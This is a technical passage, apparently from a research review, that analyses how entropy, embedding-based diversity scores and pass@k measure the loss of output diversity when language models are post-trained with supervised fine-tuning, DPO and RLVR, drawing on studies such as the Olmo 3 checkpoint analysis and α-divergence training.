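where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Researchers compute it from the model's next-token probabilities at each position of its own sampled outputs, then average over positions. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) distinguishes it from surprisal, −log π(y_t | x, y_<t), which concerns only the token that the model actually produced.

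Token entropy can be high even where the model strongly favors one token. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this can happen when the remaining probability is spread over a long, flat tail of alternatives. If one token has a probability of 0.80 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.20 equally, the entropy is 1.88 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, even if that choice determines how the model solves the whole problem.

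Sequence entropy is the uncertainty about the entire response. It equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over sampled responses, so the same calculations can estimate it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, 2026) prove this for responses of varying length by treating the decision to stop as one more token. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and cut them off at 4,000 tokens, which makes the estimate slightly too low if some responses would have run longer.

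Entropy over answers is the quantity in the table above, −Σ π(m) log π(m), where π(m) is the total probability of mode m. Researchers estimate it by sorting sampled responses into modes and using each mode's share of the sample as π(m). Small samples make this estimate too low, by an average of about 0.06 nats for 16 responses and three common modes. With 16 responses, a mode with a probability of 1% also has only a 15% chance of appearing in the sample.

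These quantities can move in opposite directions. For example, a model's first token might choose evenly between two methods, with each of the next 100 tokens having an entropy of 0.10 nats because the wording can vary a little. The average token entropy is then 0.106 nats, the sequence entropy is 10.7 and the entropy over methods is 0.69. If training makes the model always choose the first method but raises the entropy of each later token to 0.20, average token entropy rises to 0.198 and sequence entropy to 20, while the entropy over methods falls to zero. Lochab and colleagues cite *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) for this kind of mismatch, in which a model stays uncertain about individual tokens but its final solutions narrow to a small set.

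If the wording had stayed the same, losing the second method would have lowered average token entropy only from 0.106 to 0.099. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO has its strongest effect at such branching tokens, for example where a proof begins by contradiction or by induction, and leaves less important tokens relatively uncertain. An average over all tokens would then hide most of the loss of diversity.

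Length particularly distorts sequence entropy, which sums uncertainty over every token. Cheng and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. For Gemma-3-12B writing stories, sequence entropy rose by 29% after tuning, from 692 to 892 nats, while the branching factor, roughly the effective number of choices per token, fell by 75%, from 8.7 to 2.2. Their figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, which more than offset the drop in choices per token. On mathematics problems, the same model's sequence entropy fell by 88%.

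Sequence entropy also mostly reflects variation in wording. Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B had a sequence entropy of 40.5 nats on mathematics, with a standard error of 2.5. If the model stopped using one of two equally common solution methods, the entropy over methods would fall by 0.69 nats, which is far too small to detect with that standard error.

Token entropy is an unreliable substitute for variety of meaning, even when divided by length. Cheng and colleagues used a regression to relate entropy per token to the average distance between responses' meanings, controlling for length and task. The slope was nearly three times as steep in the tuned models as in the base models, so the same fall in token entropy can accompany very different changes in variety of meaning, depending on the model.

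Sampling temperature affects every one of these measures, and using the same temperature for all models doesn't cancel the effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. If the three answers are single tokens, entropy at temperature 1 is 15% lower for the β = 0.5 optimum than for the reference policy. At temperature 0.6 it is 42% lower (0.473 versus 0.814). The lower temperature exaggerates the difference between the same two policies.

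### Olmo 3 from base model to finished model

The developers of the Olmo 3 family of language models released a checkpoint from every stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, to find out which stages reduce diversity. The checkpoints come from one base model and three lineages.

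- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models. DPO on about 200,000 pairs came next, followed by RLVR with a variant of GRPO.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of training, but their fine-tuning examples came from a broader mix of sources, and they had a different set of about 260,000 preference pairs.
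- The six RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to RLVR.

The experimenters gave each model 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so two Think responses that reach an answer by different reasoning but explain it the same way would look alike.

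They used four diversity scores. For lexical diversity, they counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens (n-grams) across the 16 responses. If the responses contain T n-grams, of which U are distinct, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is

U / [V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)].

The denominator is the number of distinct items expected from T random draws. It is supposed to correct for length, but the correction is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 responses of 300 tokens each, the denominator is 4,687, compared with 4,800 without the correction. The score is then almost the plain ratio of distinct to total n-grams, which tends to fall as texts get longer.

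Semantic diversity is again an average distance, in this case the cosine distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of the responses' meanings. A score of 0 means that all the embeddings are the same. Length affects the score too, because an embedding has a fixed size regardless of the text's length. Cheng and colleagues note that an embedding often averages over the whole text, which can dilute differences between long responses.

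The Vendi Score turns the same embeddings into an effective number of distinct responses. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K matrix of similarities between responses, divided by K. The score is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues sometimes describe it as a number of modes, but it can be far from the number of methods. If eight responses use one method and eight use another, with identical embeddings within each method and a similarity of 0.80 between the two, the score is 1.38. Sixteen wordings of a single method, each with a similarity of 0.95 to the others, score 1.37. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that agreement between the Vendi Score and the average distance isn't independent confirmation, since both use the same embeddings.

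For the last score, a classifier predicts whether the sentences in one response imply or contradict those in another. A score of 0 means the responses imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. The classifier compares sentences by position, so two responses that make the same points in a different order can score as less consistent than they are.

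Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, found about 80 diversity measures under more than 100 names. They sort many of them by three properties: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Mode-seeking mainly affects balance, because the policy shifts probability from some modes to others. Yet almost none of the work they surveyed measures balance alone, and average distances are among the most common measures. An average distance depends on both balance and disparity, so a 15–1 split between two methods at a distance of 0.80 scores 0.10, the same as an 8–8 split at a distance of 0.19.

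### What each stage removed

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in the Think lineage and 23% in the Instruct lineage. Part of the reason is that the Think model had less diversity left before DPO, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third in the Instruct lineage. Individual tasks differ even more. In the Instruct lineage, DPO removed 63% of base diversity on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, and added 21% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These changes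 vary too much to infer the nature of DPO's objective from any one of them.

Supervised fine-tuning caused by far the largest drop in the Think lineage, even though its loss, a forward KL from the training examples to the policy, is the textbook mass-covering objective. This is probably because the examples came from only two teachers. A model that faithfully covers their answers will still be much less varied than one trained on a large part of the internet.

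Karouzos and colleagues make this point about fine-tuning, but they also call DPO "mode-seeking by construction". They suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think model because the preferred and rejected responses were both already close to the mode, which left only small gradients. The diversity losses at each stage can't confirm this, because they would look the same if the Instruct lineage's preference pairs favored one style more consistently and so gave DPO a narrower target.

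The study can't isolate the effect of the data either, because the lineages aren't really parallel. Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round of fine-tuning restored some of that diversity, leaving the 38% loss in the table. The amount restored could depend on the broader examples, the extra training or the starting point. The preference pairs also differed between lineages. Running DPO on the fine-tuned Think model with the Instruct pairs, and on the fine-tuned Instruct model with the Think pairs, would separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the starting model. The abstract's conclusion that data composition determines the collapse is stronger than the evidence supports. The body of the paper describes the two more accurately as "co-varying".

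The lineages also differ in whether the models reason before answering. To test the effect of this, the experimenters made the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the weights and not in the response format. Their figures support this for mathematics and programming but not for summarization. On Reddit posts, the average distance between summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. Quality also fell sharply, so some of this variety probably came from bad summaries.

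RLVR slightly increased diversity in the Think lineage and reduced it in the Instruct lineage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let the Think model recover modes that earlier stages had suppressed. But none of the RLVR stages they studied used a KL penalty, so they can't compare training with and without one. The RL-Zero models' high diversity is also less impressive because most of them had changed little from the base model on GSM8K. Their accuracy on that task was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

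### Varied words, similar meanings

On story writing, the Think lineage's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Other open-ended tasks show the same pattern. Averaged over all 15 tasks, lexical diversity rose from 0.43 to 0.58. It fell on some tasks, including GSM8K (from 0.45 to 0.32).

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express the same content in varied vocabulary. But the lexical score also depends on repetition within each response. It pools the n-grams from all 16 responses, so a phrase repeated within one response counts the same as a phrase shared by two. Sixteen completely different stories, each consisting of one passage repeated five times, would score only about 0.2. Cheng and colleagues found that longer responses from base models tended to be more predictable per token, and that tuning usually weakened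 or reversed this tendency. Much of the rise in lexical diversity may therefore come from less repetition within each story rather than greater differences between stories.

On PRISM, which covers contested values, the finished Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, but its contradiction-based score was 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model, so its responses still contradicted each other on balance. The experimenters can't tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or was just inconsistent. On GSM8K, skipping the reasoning step raised this score from 0.70 to 0.87 and left the average distance almost unchanged. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, so the extra contradictions, which the score counts as diversity, probably came from wrong answers.

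The experimenters checked whether temperature and response length could explain their results. The study's sampling settings lowered the base model's semantic diversity by 11% on average compared with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0. This is small compared with the losses across training stages, but they didn't repeat the test on the trained models, where the effect could differ. For length, they averaged each task's results over all 13 models and found no clear relation between length and diversity across tasks. That doesn't show whether a model's diversity score would change if it started writing longer responses to the same prompts.

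### Wrong answers removed and correct answers narrowed

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance twice, once among all 16 responses and once among only the correct ones. If a model loses diversity only because it makes fewer mistakes, the first number falls and the second stays the same.

This works as intended in the three-answer example. If different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance between two responses is 0.58 for the reference policy and 0.46 for the β = 0.5 optimum. Among correct responses, the average is 0.32 for both, compared with only 0.02 for the narrowed policy.

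The table gives their results for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
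| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On most tasks, more than half of the fall remains when wrong answers are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their text. For MBPP, they call 38% of the loss genuine narrowing, but the distances above imply 62%, so they seem to have quoted the share that comes from removing mistakes.

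These shares are rough, partly because the two models aren't always scored on the same problems. The correct-only distance can be computed only for problems with at least two correct responses out of 16. The base model got only 18% of its HumanEval responses right, so its score comes mostly from easier problems, while the Instruct model's score covers nearly all the problems.

Overall distance can also stay high while correct answers become more alike. One RL-Zero model, trained longer on programming, had an average embedding distance of 0.439 on HumanEval, slightly above the base model's. Among correct programs, the distance was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. However, the distance between the programs' syntax trees was almost unchanged, at 0.576 compared with 0.590, so the drop in embedding distance may reflect naming or comments more than structure.

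A test of whether a stage was mode-seeking should compare the resulting model with the checkpoint the stage started from, not with the base model. If RLVR had only filtered out the incorrect responses of the Instruct model's starting checkpoint, the mix of correct responses to each problem would have stayed the same, and the distance between them would have stayed roughly the same. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% during this stage, but the distance among correct responses fell from 0.137 to 0.074, a change too large for the removal of mistakes to explain. In the Think lineage, the same stage left the distance among correct GSM8K responses at about 0.05 and slightly increased it on algebra and geometry.

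The Instruct result is better evidence of concentration during RLVR than any of the overall stage losses, but it doesn't show that the model lost ways of solving problems. Lexical diversity also fell, from 0.47 to 0.36, so the model may be presenting the same range of solutions in a more standard way.

The experimenters also connect diversity among correct responses with majority voting, where a model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. On algebra, two models were each about 49% accurate, but the one with twice the diversity among correct responses gained 15 percentage points from voting, compared with 7 for the other. In mathematics, though, all correct solutions to a problem normally give the same final answer, so using several methods doesn't directly add votes for it. The gain depends instead on whether the wrong answers agree with each other, which makes it weak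 evidence about whether a model has lost solution methods.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) proposes an embedding measure that is better suited to testing for mode-seeking because it scores texts against a reference set. It compares how far the texts must move in embedding space to reach their nearest neighbors in the reference set with how far they must move to give every part of that set its proper share. If the two distances are equal, the diversity score is 1. In the three-answer example, with the filtered model as the reference set, the tilted optimum's correct answers score 1 at any β, and those of the narrowed policy score about 0.55. Wang and colleagues tested the measure on training datasets, not on stages of post-training. Using it there would require correct samples from the earlier checkpoint, and the score would still depend on whether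 the embeddings distinguish methods.

### Entropy bonuses

A common response to falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Lochab and colleagues tested whether this makes correct solutions more varied. They trained on 10,000 competition mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and measured what fraction of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution didn't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The results, averaged over their benchmarks, were as follows.

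| Training method | Distinct expressions among correct solutions |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.182 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus in the objective | 0.154 |
| GRPO with extra credit for high-entropy tokens | 0.181 |
| UCPO | 0.215 |

The entropy bonus produced less variety than ordinary GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. In a small problem with 20 possible answers, 3 of them correct, the same kind of bonus did keep the correct answers balanced, but it also moved probability to wrong ones. The exact optimum explains both effects. With an entropy coefficient τ and no KL penalty, it is proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), so all correct answers are equally likely, and in this problem the wrong ones get a total of 0.03% at τ = 0.1 and 43% at τ = 0.5. (Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that wrong answers get exactly zero when τ is small enough, but this formula gives them some probability at every τ.)

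The small problem has only one string per answer, so the policy can gain entropy only by spreading probability over more answers. A language model can also gain entropy by varying its wording, which may be why the bonus failed with language models. Lochab and colleagues give another reason. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO's reward term has no gradient, so the bonus alone determines the update and pushes the model toward every other output, including wrong ones. *STARE* (2026) adds that entropy bonuses are very sensitive to their coefficient and that sampling at a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

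UCPO, or uniform-correct policy optimization, is Lochab and colleagues' alternative. It maximizes

log μ − τ KL(u‖π⁺),

where μ is again the policy's accuracy, π⁺ is the policy conditioned on being correct, and u gives every correct answer the same probability. The second term ignores wrong answers, so the policy can't satisfy it by making more mistakes. Its higher score doesn't show that GRPO had lost modes relative to the filtered model, however, because UCPO aims for u instead. Like MARA's target, u also treats every string as a separate answer, and the model could raise its count of distinct expressions by changing notation without finding a new method.

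## Comparing pass@1 with pass@k

Experimenters can also measure whether a model's answers are correct, without comparing their wording. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Many researchers take this as a sign that training has made the model's answers more accurate but less varied.

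If a model solves a problem with probability p on a single try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited sample

The experimenter doesn't know p. The standard method draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average whatever p is. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula does not. With p = 0.01 and k = n = 100, the true pass@k is 0.63, but that shortcut averages 0.47.

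An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, especially when k is close to n. At k = n, all the answers form a single group, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. For a problem with p = 0.005 and k = n = 256, the true value is 0.72 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45. Drawing 1,024 answers and keeping k at 256 reduces the standard deviation to 0.17. For k above n, no unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of any estimate from n answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k.

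Published curves often run to k = n. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets n to the largest k on each curve, usually 128, 256 or 1,024. The right-hand end, where base models tend to overtake trained ones, is therefore the noisiest part for problems that a model rarely solves. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this noise, but some mathematics benchmarks have only 30. Neighboring points on a curve also come from the same answers, so a lead that lasts from k = 64 to k = 256 counts as roughly one observation.

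### What crossing curves measure

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.2, while the trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model leads up to k = 3, and the base model leads from k = 4. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same rate. When a trained model leads at k = 1 but falls behind at larger k, its success rate is higher on average but less even across problems.

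*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights proportional to (1 − τ)^(k−1). The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1.2%. If a model's success rate on a problem fell from 50% to 5%, its pass@256 would hardly change. Pass@256 is therefore close to the share of problems that the model solves more than about once in a few hundred tries.

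These formulas do not depend on how a model's correct answers to a problem are divided among different solutions. In the three-answer example, the tilted optimum and the narrowed policy are equally accurate, so their pass@k is the same at every k (0.986 at k = 2 and 0.998 at k = 3). The reference policy, which is correct half the time, has a lower pass@k at every k. A researcher who looked only at pass@k would therefore miss the narrowed policy's loss of diversity. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct samples belong to different modes, is 0.32 for the optimum and 0.02 for the narrowed policy.

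Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that with a pass/fail reward, the exact optimum is more accurate than the reference policy on every problem the reference can solve at all. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the optimum at β = 0.1 would solve it about 96% of the time. The optimum's curve therefore never falls below the reference's, so a narrow target can't explain a crossing. The same holds without a KL penalty, since the highest average reward comes from solving every solvable problem.

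Zhou's explanation is that training rarely samples the correct answers it needs to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, and GRPO gets essentially no signal from them. Updates on easier problems still change the shared parameters, which can make the model lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B over three seeds, Zhou found that GRPO's pass@k losses were on problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but could often solve within 256 tries. Zhou selected these problems using different samples from those used to measure pass@k, so lucky draws during selection did not inflate the base model's score.

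To check the explanation, Zhou also replaced the GRPO loss with a KL penalty toward the base model on problems where the base model had failed in all eight sampled attempts. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with ordinary GRPO, as one would expect if updates from other problems were causing the damage.

In the textbook account of mode-seeking, a policy settles on one part of the target and avoids whatever the target excludes. A problem with a success rate of zero also fits this account poorly, because the policy has moved to wrong answers, which the target mostly excludes and the reverse KL penalizes heavily. The account fits better across problems, since if shared parameters force a choice between the two rows of the table, the trained model's row has more than twice the average reward of the other.

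### Base models that overtake at large k

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they were trained from on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and gave both models the same prompts, without worked examples. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

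They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows percentages at successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
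| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The training-problem columns are more useful for judging the objective, because the optimum's guarantee applies to the problems the model trains on. On those problems, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 problems, while pass@1 more than quadrupled. Poor generalization to new problems therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The loss in pass@k is small early in training and depends on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, using results from step 150 for GRPO. On the test problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1. On the easier MATH500 set, all six exceeded the base model's pass@256. Their summary that base models consistently overtake RLVR-trained models is therefore too strong for these runs.

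Success rates on individual problems show why the pass@k curves cross. On Minerva, training produced more problems with success rates near 1, fewer with rates around 0.1 or 0.2, and more with a rate of exactly 0. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The trained model may still be able to solve the other four, since a problem it never solves in 1,024 tries could have a success rate of about 0.2%.

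By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Because its target includes the stronger model's solutions, this result is weak evidence about the direction of a divergence, but it shows that fine-tuned models can outperform their base models at large k.

To test whether low entropy explained the crossings, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. They conclude that reduced entropy contributes to the trained model's disadvantage but does not fully account for it.

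Matching two models' average entropy doesn't equalize their chances of reaching a rare solution, because a higher temperature spreads probability at every token, including tokens that only affect wording. Temperature also strongly affects what pass@k can detect. Suppose a solution depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model picks the right one 1% of the time at temperature 1 and always succeeds after that. Its pass@256 is 92% at temperature 1 but only 11% at temperature 0.6. A low pass@256 at 0.6 therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the solution.

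### Lucky guesses at large k

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, which inflates their pass@k scores. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct.

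There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times and inspected some of its decisions themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because it appeared after the base model's training data ended.

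The lead was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the problems in the first two sets within a few tries, perhaps because it had seen them before, and that Minerva's physics questions were too different from the training problems. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the reply still comes mainly from two small sets of hard problems and one pair of models.

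Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from lucky guesses. They read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the remaining 18. The pass@k curves for the base and trained models also crossed in programming, where a guess will almost never pass the required tests.

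Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead on problems with short numerical answers, particularly at k = 1,024, but it can't easily explain the programming results. The two hand checks on AIME are too small to contradict Wen and colleagues, and they concern a 7-billion-parameter model rather than a 32-billion-parameter one. The judge might also reject valid but roughly written solutions, which would hurt the base model more.

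Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning and that each group of samples is large. The theorem treats all correct reasoning as one class. So does CoT-Pass@K, which for one problem equals 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the probability of a fully correct response. A model's CoT-Pass@K could therefore improve at every k even if the model lost all but one way of solving each problem.

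### Opposite changes in diversity with similar pass@k

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, show this blind spot in trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems. Their two main methods were GRPO without a KL penalty and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples eight answers to a problem, keeps the shortest correct one and trains the model to imitate it. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 samples per problem.

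| Measure | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Final pass@1 | 0.571 | 0.634 |
| Final pass@8 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Final pass@32 | 0.972 | 0.969 |

Diversity rose with RFT and fell with GRPO in every seed. In a paired comparison using the two seeds with complete records, GRPO's pass@1 was 0.058 higher than RFT's, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 0.071. The experimenters detected no difference at k = 8 or k = 32, but they calculated that the test could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 0.02 to 0.03 there.

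Much of the change in the number of distinct final answers reflects accuracy. Each GSM8K problem has a single correct answer, so a model that gives more distinct answers is giving more distinct wrong ones. To account for this, the experimenters measured the fraction of three-word sequences that were distinct in correct solutions only. The fraction was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for RFT, and cutting all solutions to the same length left nearly the same gap. This is better evidence that GRPO's solutions are less varied, though it comes from two seeds and measures wording more than method.

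GRPO's higher pass@1 and nearly equal pass@8 suggest that its extra successes came mostly on problems that both GRPO and RFT usually solve within eight tries. GSM8K also left little room for a difference at k = 32, since each model failed on only about three problems out of 100. The experimenters therefore repeated the comparison on the hardest problems in MATH-500, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO was detectably ahead of RFT at k = 1 and k = 2, but not from k = 4 onward.

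That harder test also shows why a comparison needs to include the starting model, which scored higher than both trained models at every k. RFT scored detectably lower than the starting model up to k = 4, by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, while GRPO's deficit was never large enough to rule out chance. GRPO scored higher than RFT on these problems only because its score had dropped less.

These experiments don't show whether the direction of the divergence caused the difference in diversity. Imitating sampled solutions minimizes a forward KL, but RFT's target favors the shortest correct solution, and GRPO has a different target and also learns from wrong answers. The models are also small, and Rath and colleagues don't claim that larger ones would change in the same way.

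### Changing the divergence with the target fixed

The strongest case for using pass@k to study mode-seeking comes from Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They keep one target, the filtered model (the reference policy conditioned on being correct), and change only the divergence that training minimizes. Their α-divergences form a family:

D_α(π, π_ref⁺) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α π_ref⁺(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

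As α approaches 0 this becomes the forward KL, KL(π_ref⁺‖π), and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref⁺).

Their training method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current policy and gives each one a credit of

[π_ref⁺(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1,

capped at 10. Wrong answers always get −1. A correct answer gets 0 if the policy gives it its target probability. If the policy gives it only a tenth of that, it gets 9 at α = 0 but just 0.002 at α = 0.999. A small α therefore strongly favors correct answers that have become too rare, while an α near 1 treats all correct answers almost alike, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

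The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so lucky guesses aren't a concern. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others, drawing 256 samples per problem at temperature 1. The last column gives the entropy of the model's lemma choices, a measure of how varied they were.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Entropy of lemmas |
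|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |

Moving toward the reverse KL raised pass@1 by about 10 points and lowered pass@256 by about 7. Because the starting model, problems and target were the same throughout, this is much better evidence of the divergence's effect than comparing a base model with a GRPO model.

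Small differences in the pass@256 column mean little, because each percentage point is two problems and k equals n. Pass@256 fell from 86.0 at α = 0.96 to 81.5 at α = 0.97, but such a small change in α is unlikely to have caused the drop. The gain over the starting model at α = 0.25 is also uncertain. The α = 0.25 model solved seven problems that the starting model missed and missed three that the starting model solved, which could easily happen by chance. At α = 0.999, the model solved six problems that the starting model missed and missed sixteen that the starting model solved.

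Part of the trend can arise even if every theorem has only one proof. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the divergence splits into two terms,

(1 − μ^α) / [α(1 − α)] + μ^α D_α(π⁺, π_ref⁺),

where μ is the policy's accuracy on a problem. The first term depends only on accuracy, and the second on how the policy divides its probability among correct answers. If that division stays fixed, the benefit of a small increase in accuracy is proportional to μ^(α−1). Compared with a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, a problem that it solves 1% of the time gets almost the same weight at α = 0.999, 29 times the weight at α = 0.25 and 90 times the weight at α = 0. (In practice the cap on credits limits these weights.) A small α thus protects the problems that determine pass@256, whether or not it preserves different proofs of the same theorem.

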